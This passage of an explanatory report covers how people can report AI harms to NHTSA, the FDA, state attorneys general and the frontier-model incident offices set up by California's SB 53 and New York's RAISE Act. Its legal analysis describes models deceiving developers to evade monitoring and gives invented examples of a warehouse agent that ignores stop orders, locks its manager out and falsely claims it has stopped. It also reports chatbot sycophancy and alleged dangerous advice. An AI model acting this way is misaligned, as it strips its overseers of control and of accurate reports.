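The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes complaints about vehicles through an online form and a telephone hotline. The form has a field for the vehicle identification number, which an owner can read off the dashboard but a robotaxi passenger or a pedestrian probably won't have. NHTSA publishes the complaints, and its defect investigators search them for patterns. No law requires the agency to investigate or reply to an individual complaint.

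Federal law covers software more clearly in cars than in the products the CPSC regulates. It defines a vehicle defect to include defects in performance as well as in parts or materials. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, NHTSA stated that its authority extends to automated driving technology and to software, including updates that a company installs after the sale. NHTSA can demand records from a manufacturer and order it to notify owners and fix a defect for free, though most companies announce a recall before NHTSA orders one.

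NHTSA also gets information from companies. In June 2021 it ordered the makers and operators of automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. The order covers only crashes, so if a robotaxi runs a red light without crashing, NHTSA may depend on a witness to learn of it.

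A person who wants a decision from NHTSA can file a defect petition. Section 30162 of title 49 of the U.S. Code allows any interested person to ask NHTSA to open a proceeding on whether a vehicle has a safety defect. The petition must state the facts and briefly describe what the person wants NHTSA to do. NHTSA must grant or deny it within 120 days. If NHTSA denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If NHTSA grants the petition, it must start the proceeding promptly, but granting a petition does not mean it has found a defect.

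This duty is much stronger than any the FTC or the CPSC owes to someone who reports a danger, but NHTSA doesn't always meet the deadline. In 2019 an investor filed a petition about Teslas that had allegedly accelerated on their own, which Tesla dismissed as the work of a short-seller. NHTSA denied the petition more than a year later, in January 2021, after concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The petitioner still got a published explanation based on data from the cars, which an ordinary complaint would not have produced.

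Courts offer little help to a petitioner who disagrees with a denial. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on *Heckler* and held that it could not review NHTSA's refusal to reopen an investigation. A petitioner could still ask a court to enforce the 120-day limit, but NHTSA might then deny the petition.

### How a school district's videos contributed to a recall

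In September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Nobody was hurt. A video reached the news, and on October 17 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2,000 vehicles, the first stage of a formal investigation.

The best evidence then came from Austin, Texas, where cameras on the school district's buses record cars passing illegally. In a letter to Waymo on November 20, the district counted 19 violations by its vehicles since the start of the school year. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until they could obey the law, but Waymo did not agree. NHTSA obtained the letter and, on December 3, sent Waymo a detailed demand for information about the violations and its software.

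Waymo filed a voluntary recall that month for more than 3,000 vehicles. It owned and ran the fleet and had already updated the software in November, so no customer had to visit a garage. But the recall put the defect and the fix on public record and made Waymo answerable if the fix failed. The district recorded more violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, opened its own investigation.

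NHTSA's investigation led to a recall in less than two months, which is very fast. By comparison, the agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021 after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles, and the resulting recall of about two million cars came in December 2023. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to find out whether the recall had worked, because some of the updated cars had also crashed.

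The Austin reports were unusually easy to act on because the district had video and could show the same behavior repeatedly, one company had built the software and operated the cars, and the law on passing a stopped school bus is simple. A driver who reports that a car "felt unsafe" gives NHTSA much less to work with, although hundreds of similar reports can make up for that. In February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason.

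### Reporting a medical device to the FDA

The FDA takes reports about medical devices through its MedWatch program. Patients and their families use a simpler form than doctors do. They can file it online or by mail, and they can call a toll-free number for help. A report can describe an injury, a malfunction or a mistake in using a device. If an AI tool that reads brain scans missed a stroke, the patient, a relative or the radiologist could report it.

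Device reports go into a searchable public database, long known as MAUDE, after the FDA removes the names of patients and the people who reported. The FDA warns users that a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. The cause is even harder to establish when the device is an AI tool, because a patient whose stroke was missed, for example, may not know whether software was involved.

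No statute requires the FDA to investigate a MedWatch report by a certain date or to tell the sender the result. A person who wants an answer can file a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA issue a rule or take some other action. FDA regulations call for a response within 180 days, but that response can be a note explaining that the agency has not been able to reach a decision, as it often is for complicated petitions. If the FDA refuses a petition to act against a particular company, *Heckler* makes the refusal very hard to challenge in court.

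The FDA can inspect factories and seize devices, and it can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death. It also controls whether many devices can be sold, while the CPSC and NHTSA generally do not approve products before sale.

### When is a health chatbot a medical device?

The FDA can use those powers only if the product is a medical device, which for software depends mainly on intended use. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing a disease or other condition. In 2016 Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

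Two chatbots could therefore run on the same model and give the same answers but have different legal status. One sold to help people relax after work is a wellness product, while one sold to treat depression is a device and usually needs FDA authorization before it goes on sale. The FDA's policy has been not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk apps that may legally be devices, such as those that remind people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder to practice their coping skills.

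Software that gives recommendations to health care professionals is also excluded from the definition of a device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. The exclusion doesn't apply to software that advises patients, so an AI program that suggests a diagnosis may escape regulation if it advises a doctor, but not if it advises the patient directly. This makes some sense, because a doctor is better able to notice a mistake.

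In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none of this kind. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with major depression, and how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription. The FDA was therefore prepared to treat an AI therapist as a medical device, but only if it was sold as one.

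Two months later, in January 2026, the FDA published guidance that loosened its rules for borderline medical devices. It said it would not enforce device requirements against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. It also widened the wellness category to include some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, if the maker doesn't offer them for medical purposes. This was a change from July 2025, when the FDA sent the wristband maker Whoop a warning letter about a blood-pressure feature.

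General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's authority because their makers disclaim medical purposes. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Despite such a disclaimer, FDA regulations allow the agency to infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design and the circumstances of its sale. Someone could fairly argue that a company that invites people to upload their blood tests expects them to ask what is wrong with them. OpenAI could reply that explaining a test result is different from making a diagnosis. The January guidance suggests that the FDA was in no hurry to resolve this question.

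How the FDA responds to the woman worried about her brother therefore depends a good deal on how the product is marketed. If he had been using an app sold to treat psychosis, she could report its advice about his medication to MedWatch as a device problem, and the FDA could ask why the app was on sale. But he was using a general-purpose chatbot, so the FDA can answer that it is not a device.

### What each agency must do

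Each agency has at least one duty with a deadline, but the sender has to use the right procedure to trigger it.

| Agency | What it must do | By when | What it may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Send a complete report of harm to the manufacturer and publish it | 5 business days to send it, then usually 10 to publish | Requests to investigate or recall the product, and risks it decides are not risks of injury |
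| NHTSA | Grant or deny a defect petition, and publish the reasons for a denial | 120 days, which it sometimes misses | Any individual complaint that is not a petition |
| FDA | Respond to a citizen petition | 180 days, though the response may only explain a delay | Any individual MedWatch report |

Companies often face shorter deadlines than the agencies do. A manufacturer, importer or retailer generally has to tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a dangerous defect. A carmaker has five working days to notify NHTSA after deciding that a safety defect exists. A device maker has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning, from any source, that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It therefore helps to send the company a copy of any report filed with one of these agencies and keep proof of the date, so the company can't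 say it didn't know about the problem.

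## What can a state attorney general do with a complaint?

Every US state has an attorney general, a chief legal officer who enforces the state's consumer-protection laws and can sue companies that break them. For the woman worried about her brother, this office is a better place to complain than the CPSC or the FDA, because nobody has to decide first whether a chatbot is an "article" or a medical device. The attorney general can also seek penalties and refunds that the FTC often can't, but like the FTC, generally chooses which complaints to pursue.

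### From a complaint to a lawsuit

She can usually file a complaint online. Many state forms accept attachments, so she could include her brother's conversations, which she couldn't do on the FTC's form. The office then has several options:

- *Mediation.* Staff in many offices forward the complaint to the company and ask for a response. This can get someone a refund, but the company doesn't have to agree to anything. It suits the sister's problem badly, because she isn't the account holder and the company may refuse to discuss her brother's conversations with her.
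- *A civil investigative demand.* This is a compulsory request for documents or testimony, which some states call a subpoena. The attorney general can issue one before suing anybody, and a company that objects has to persuade a judge to narrow or block it. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as mental health tools.
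- *A settlement.* The company promises to change what it does and may pay money. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of an AI tool that it sold to hospitals.
- *A lawsuit.* The attorney general asks a court to order changes, impose penalties or make the company repay consumers.

A case can take years, which is too slow for a family that needs help right away. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled in August 2026, ending a trial, by agreeing to pay $18 billion and promising stronger child-safety measures (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

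### Why these laws reach chatbots

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Legislatures wrote these bans in general terms so that they wouldn't have to pass a new law for each new product or trick. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says, "No law has an AI exemption."

Florida's statute, for example, applies to "trade or commerce", which includes providing or distributing any good, service or "thing of value", whether tangible or intangible, by sale "or otherwise". A chatbot is a service, and the words "or otherwise" cover people who use it for free. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's suit against OpenAI, adds that people who use ChatGPT without paying still provide valuable data in exchange.

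Florida courts call a practice unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. This standard is looser than the FTC's three-part test, although Florida argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under that test too. The state's test for deception is much like the FTC's, and the attorney general can rely on a company's whole advertising campaign even if the sister can't point to a false claim herself.

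State laws differ. New York's general consumer statute used to cover only deception, but a new law lets the attorney general also pursue unfair and abusive conduct. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), only the attorney general can bring those claims, and private lawsuits remain limited to deception. Conduct can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interest. That could include a chatbot that presents itself as a trusted friend and then gives dangerous advice. The new law also protects businesses, so it could help the logistics company with the stolen files if the company found out who was responsible.

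Broad laws let a state attorney general bring a case, but the state can still lose. The company can raise the defenses it would use against the FTC, including the First Amendment, and argue that the chatbot's answer didn't cause the harm.

### The December 2025 letter to 13 companies

On December 9, 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and six other companies. Morristown Minute's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Tech Companies to Curb Harmful AI Chatbots* reports that 42 attorneys general took part, led by those of New Jersey, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

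They were worried about two kinds of output. They defined sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing the user's approval, for example by validating doubts or fueling anger. They defined delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person. The second definition is broad enough to cover an ordinary factual error, but their examples were serious. In one that closely resembles the sister's report, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

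In the text that the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, the attorneys general relied mainly on existing duties to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online, and they didn't claim to need new powers. They also suggested that some conversations might break criminal laws, such as those against encouraging a crime, or state laws against giving mental health advice without a license.

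The attorneys general asked the companies to commit, by January 16, 2026, to 16 changes. One was to have procedures for recalling a product, including a chatbot, if they couldn't stop it from producing dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs. The attorneys general pointed to the CPSC's recall checklist as an example, although the CPSC probably couldn't order the recall of a chatbot app.

A recall is practical when a chatbot runs on its developer's servers. In April 2025, OpenAI took only a few days to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers. Meta, one of the companies that received the letter, had released several such models.

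Other demands concerned user reports. Companies were to set up clear complaint channels, including anonymous ones, and test that they worked. They were also to keep a public log of incidents, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs. These steps would help people like the Utah mother who couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI.

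The letter also contains some evidence that these offices receive complaints and that staff read them. The attorneys general wrote that many of their offices had received "many similar complaints" about AI interactions. They didn't say how many complaints there were or what any office had done with them. The specific cases they cited came from news reports, an advocacy group, a court case and a medical journal.

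A company would not have broken any law by ignoring the letter, but it would have found it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the danger. In Florida, for instance, a violation is willful, and so subject to penalties, if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. At least five of the states whose attorneys general signed the letter, including Florida and Iowa, sued OpenAI in 2026.

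### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The case appears to be the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state wants to hold Altman personally liable.

All ten counts rest on Florida law, and none depends on an AI statute:

- Four counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices. One of these uses the federal law on children's online privacy as a standard for what is unfair, without suing under that law.
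- Two allege negligence and gross negligence.
- Two treat ChatGPT as a product that was defectively designed and sold without adequate warnings.
- One alleges that OpenAI fraudulently described ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.
- One alleges a public nuisance, an old legal claim over harm to a whole community.

The state mainly alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. It alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to one week. It describes a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. It also alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting how his handgun worked, minutes before he killed two people.

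Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting verifiable consent. It is also asking for damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so the total could be large, but a court would have to decide what counts as one violation.

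The 83-page document never mentions consumer complaints to the attorney general. Its 128 footnotes mostly cite news articles, research, OpenAI's own statements and lawsuits by private individuals. The state says it investigated before suing, so complaints may have helped without being mentioned. The families who sued OpenAI or spoke to reporters clearly influenced the case, but there is no sign that people who filed complaints did.

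Some of the state's material is weak. The Florida Attorney General cites a study in which people using AI diagnosed medical conditions no better than people without it. This suggests that ChatGPT is unreliable for diagnosis, but not that it is worse than going without. Much of the document is about Altman's honesty with colleagues and investors, which has little to do with what ChatGPT told anyone in Florida. The evidence about advertising and rushed tests is more useful because it concerns choices the company made.

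### Arizona's suit against OpenAI

Arizona sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) summarized the case as being about deceptive practices and risks to minors. Levy reported that the state alleges ChatGPT prompts teenagers to reveal personal details and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. This consumer case is separate from Arizona's criminal investigation over AI agents.

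At least seven other states brought similar suits that week, including both Republican-led and Democratic-led states if Arizona is counted. Iowa's allegations are the most similar to the sister's report. According to Levy, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia.

Arizona's consumer-fraud statute lets a court stop a deceptive practice, order the company to repay consumers and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Levy's account of the eight suits mentions no complaints from residents. The Arizona Attorney General's website, which carries *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, has special complaint forms for gasoline prices and dry wells but none for AI, so an Arizona parent would use the general consumer form.

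OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average doesn't address the states' main concern, because the harm probably falls on a small number of heavy or vulnerable users.

### New York's whistleblower portal and AI unit

On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's whistleblower portal. *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* (Maimin and McGee, 2019) reported that the office welcomed all whistleblower complaints when it launched the portal in 2019. People could file anonymously, but they first had to download Tor, a browser that hides a user's location, according to Cadwalader's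 *NY AG Launches Online Whistleblower Portal*.

Outsiders can apparently use the portal too. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the alert was aimed at workers with inside knowledge but directed "employees and others" with information about possible violations to the portal. That wording would include a contractor who tests models, and probably the university researcher who found the flaw in four companies' models. The researcher would still need to explain which law a company may have broken, because a flaw isn't illegal in itself. The office listed data security, fraud and hacking among the subjects it can pursue, so the logistics company could reasonably send its report there as well.

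Two months later, on November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will investigate AI-related scams, privacy violations and safety risks, help other investigators in the office with technical questions, and, from January 2027, lead enforcement of the state's frontier-model law. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reported that the office was still building the team.

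ASSET doesn't have a separate public form, so New Yorkers send complaints through the attorney general's ordinary channels. The unit could make those complaints more useful by adding staff who understand what a transcript does and doesn't prove. It will also enforce some AI-specific laws. One requires companies that run AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. That law might not cover the brother's case, because he hasn't mentioned suicide and the company could deny that a general-purpose chatbot is a companion.

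### Does it matter which state you live in?

Most attorneys general have no general duty to investigate a consumer's complaint, and Florida's pleading refers to the attorney general's "wide discretion" in deciding what the public interest requires. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which gives those offices a reason to listen to residents but also to prefer cases that make the news. One person's report of a strange conversation with an AI system may get little attention until a reporter hears about it.

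State attorneys general also differ in resources. New York can set up a special unit, while a small state may have only a few consumer-protection lawyers for everything from roof repairs to data breaches. Even Florida, one of the largest states, hired a private law firm, Keller Postman, for its case against OpenAI. States can make up for limited staff by working together, as they did against Meta, or by reusing each other's research. A complaint to a small office can still matter if its staff share it with a larger one.

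### Can the federal government displace state AI laws?

Federal law can displace state law, a principle called preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, after saying he wanted to stop AI from being "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" (Storyboard18, 2025).

The case for preemption is strongest for rules about how companies build and test models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily follow dozens of different testing rules. The strictest large state could set policy for people who can't vote there, and a small company would find the legal work harder to afford than Google would. The administration also argues that a patchwork of state rules makes American companies less competitive. OpenAI made a milder version of this argument in October, when it called for policies that cover the whole industry rather than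 just one company.

On the other side, Congress has not passed a general AI safety law to replace the state laws, so preempting them now would mostly remove protections. Federal agencies have also left gaps that states can fill. The CPSC, for example, has refused to regulate what toys say. And the patchwork argument hardly applies to general bans on unfair and deceptive practices. Companies that sell cars, phones and painkillers already comply with these laws in every state, and it isn't clear why chatbot companies should find it harder.

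The 2025 executive order gives instructions to federal agencies. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, described this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026) lists a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a Commerce Department review to find laws worth challenging, and a request that the Federal Communications Commission consider national disclosure standards. The order also names areas meant to be left to the states, including children's online safety.

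Only Congress, a federal agency acting within the powers Congress gave it, or a court applying federal law or the Constitution can displace a state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a newer proposal with preemption provisions, was still a discussion draft in November 2026. By then, James had joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI safeguards.

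Florida and Arizona can therefore continue to use their consumer-protection laws against OpenAI. A federal law that preempted only AI-specific rules would probably not affect those claims, though it could take away much of ASSET's work. A broader law that barred states from regulating chatbots under any statute would threaten both the claims and ASSET's work, leaving the FTC as the sister's main option.

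## Which state offices take public reports about the most capable AI models?

Laws in California and New York each require a state office to collect reports about frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As of December 2026, only California's office takes these reports from the public, and New York's should start on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover so few kinds of events that the sister, the father, the researcher and the logistics company would all struggle to use them.

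### Reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) responsible for receiving incident reports. Cal OES mainly coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to its confidential portal. The law allows any "member of the public" to submit a report, so the sender doesn't have to live in California or have been hurt.

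Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report must contain four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Most people could provide the date and the description. Explaining why the event qualifies is harder, because the sender has to apply a disputable legal definition. The question about internal use is meant for developers, who often run models inside the company before releasing them. Someone who came across the model in a public app can answer no, but a business dealing with an unknown agent may not know.

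The law doesn't require the sender to name the model, attach a transcript or leave contact details, but Cal OES can also ask for these. If it doesn't, reports may lack the details that developers told Longpre and colleagues they need to fix a problem, and Cal OES may have no way to ask the sender for them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

The law lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that help determine how a model responds.
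2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

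Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model qualifies if it injures even one person, and the injury doesn't have to be serious, but property damage alone isn't enough. Deception of the developer qualifies without any injury, but outsiders are unlikely to see it because it would normally happen inside the company. The law excludes deception that a researcher finds by setting up a test to see whether a model will deceive people.

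A catastrophic risk is on a much larger scale. The harm at stake must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a frontier model must contribute to the harm in a material way. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
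- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some risks don't count, including those from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. Suppose a chatbot worsened the delusions of 500 people in separate conversations. Far more than 50 of them might suffer serious harm, but it would be hard to call this one incident, and the chatbot would not have done any of the three things on the list.

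Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident before the bill became law. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", which excluded near misses in those categories.

Employees who manage these risks can report a danger earlier than outsiders can, because SB 53's whistleblower protection covers them even if nothing has happened yet. An outsider who learned of the same danger would have no incident to report. The protection also extends to dangers from general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

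### Three reports tested against the definition

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to direct its driverless forklifts. The first two invented reports below come from its night manager.

- *A report that qualifies.* The agent keeps sending out forklifts after the manager orders it to stop. It locks the manager out of the system, and a forklift breaks a worker's ankle. A frontier model has escaped its user's control and someone has a bodily injury. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that the phrase refers only to its own control. But the definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of a "frontier developer or user", which supports the manager's reading.
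- *A near miss.* The agent behaves in the same way and also falsely tells the manager that it has stopped. A worker cuts the power before anyone gets hurt. This doesn't qualify, because there was no injury and the agent deceived its user rather than its developer.
- *A report that fails.* The sister reports what a chatbot told her brother. The chatbot may well run on a frontier model, and he may be seriously ill. But the model answered his messages in the ordinary way, in a product that its developer could change or switch off at any time. Calling this a loss of control would stretch the phrase a long way.

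The near miss is the most worrying of these results because the forklifts could be running again the next night. The manager could still report it to Cal OES, which could choose to read the report, but a workplace-safety regulator would have a clearer reason to act.

The other sample reports would not qualify either. The talking toy hurt nobody. The researcher found a flaw, but even if it made the models explain how to build a biological weapon, the risk would not have materialized. The logistics company's report comes closer, because an agent that breaks into a network and copies files may have carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the company would have to show that the agent ran on a frontier model and that the damage exceeded $1 billion.

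### What must Cal OES do with a report?

Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. As with federal agencies, this difference matters because California courts can order an official to carry out a clear legal duty but generally can't dictate how the official uses discretion. The night manager therefore probably couldn't force Cal OES to review the report about the broken ankle, although Cal OES would have to review the developer's report of the same event. The law sets no deadline for either review and doesn't require Cal OES to acknowledge, investigate or reply to a public report.

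Many of the AI complaints that reached the FTC were about billing and subscriptions, so an office that had to examine every submission in depth could waste a lot of time. That is a decent reason to treat the public's reports differently, but the office should still have to do a quick first check. Checking whether a report alleges a death or an injury would take a few minutes.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because reviewing public reports is optional, some may go unreviewed. The annual report doesn't have to include those, so lawmakers could wrongly conclude that the public had little to report.

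Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The CPSC normally has to send a complete report to the manufacturer within five business days. Cal OES has no such duty, and developers aren't on its list of recipients, so the company that could fix the forklift agent might never hear about the report from Cal OES.

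A sender should therefore contact the developer too. SB 53 makes this a little easier by requiring developers that release a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them, although a web form would satisfy the law.

### What can happen to the developer?

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against a large frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but face no penalty under this part of the law if they don't.

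The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its own safety framework;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow that framework, a document it must publish on how it manages catastrophic risks.

Causing an incident isn't on the list, so the forklift agent's developer would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and reported the broken ankle on the 15th day. The worker could still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

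An outsider's report is therefore most useful when it shows that a developer concealed an incident or broke a published promise. For example, if a company's framework promises to suspend a model that locks out its users, the night manager's account could be evidence that the company didn't suspend it. But Cal OES would first have to read the report and pass it to the attorney general, and the law requires neither step. The manager could save time by sending the attorney general a copy.

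### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to revise it. She signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, and they brought the act much closer to SB 53, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revisions also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

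The act now has the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, so all three test reports would have the same result in New York. The four items in a report are also the same. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public reports | Accepted now | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
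| Developer's usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report | 2027 | 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

New York gives developers one-fifth of the time that California does. Its 24-hour rule for imminent dangers is the same as California's.

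New York's deadline could make outsiders' evidence more valuable. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the night manager sent the developer the agent's logs and the worker's medical report, the developer would find it hard to claim two weeks later that it was still investigating. A message saying only that the AI "went crazy" probably wouldn't start the 72 hours.

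New York's office has no more duty to the sender than Cal OES does. It "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. It has more freedom than Cal OES to share reports, however. It can send them to other governmental entities and must consider sending them to the state attorney general where appropriate. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. An outsider might then not have to work out which state to tell.

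The Department of Financial Services can also write rules to carry out the act, a broad power that Cal OES lacks. Morrison Foerster notes that the office may add reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It might be able to require developers to record incident reports from the public and explain which ones they rejected. That would help make up for the optional review, since developers could no longer quietly ignore a warning.

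Either state may eventually let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report a developer sent to federal authorities. California's law has no such requirement, so Cal OES could receive the night manager's report and have nothing from the developer to compare it with. Congress or the courts could displace both laws altogether. DWT thinks the laws could be prime targets for the federal campaign against state AI regulation.

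In New York, as in California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report an incident, and only from large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars private lawsuits over violations, so an injured worker would have to rely on another law.

### Does New York's portal accept public reports yet?

New York opened its RAISE Portal on November 10, 2026, but only so that developers could register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the opening as a registration step, and Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the portal is for large frontier developers and requires a login. According to Bot Mutiny, the Department of Financial Services says that members of the public can report critical safety incidents "once in effect", which appears to mean once the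 law takes effect on January 1.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal and will oversee incident reporting. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act doesn't require DIGIT to take public reports through the same portal. A separate form without a login would be much better, because a witness to an accident shouldn't need an account designed for AI companies.

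Until January, a New Yorker can use the state attorney general's whistleblower portal. After that, the portal will probably remain the better choice for near misses and flaws that may involve a violation of the law, because it isn't limited to critical safety incidents. A New Yorker can also report an event to Cal OES if it meets California's definition.

### What about Illinois?

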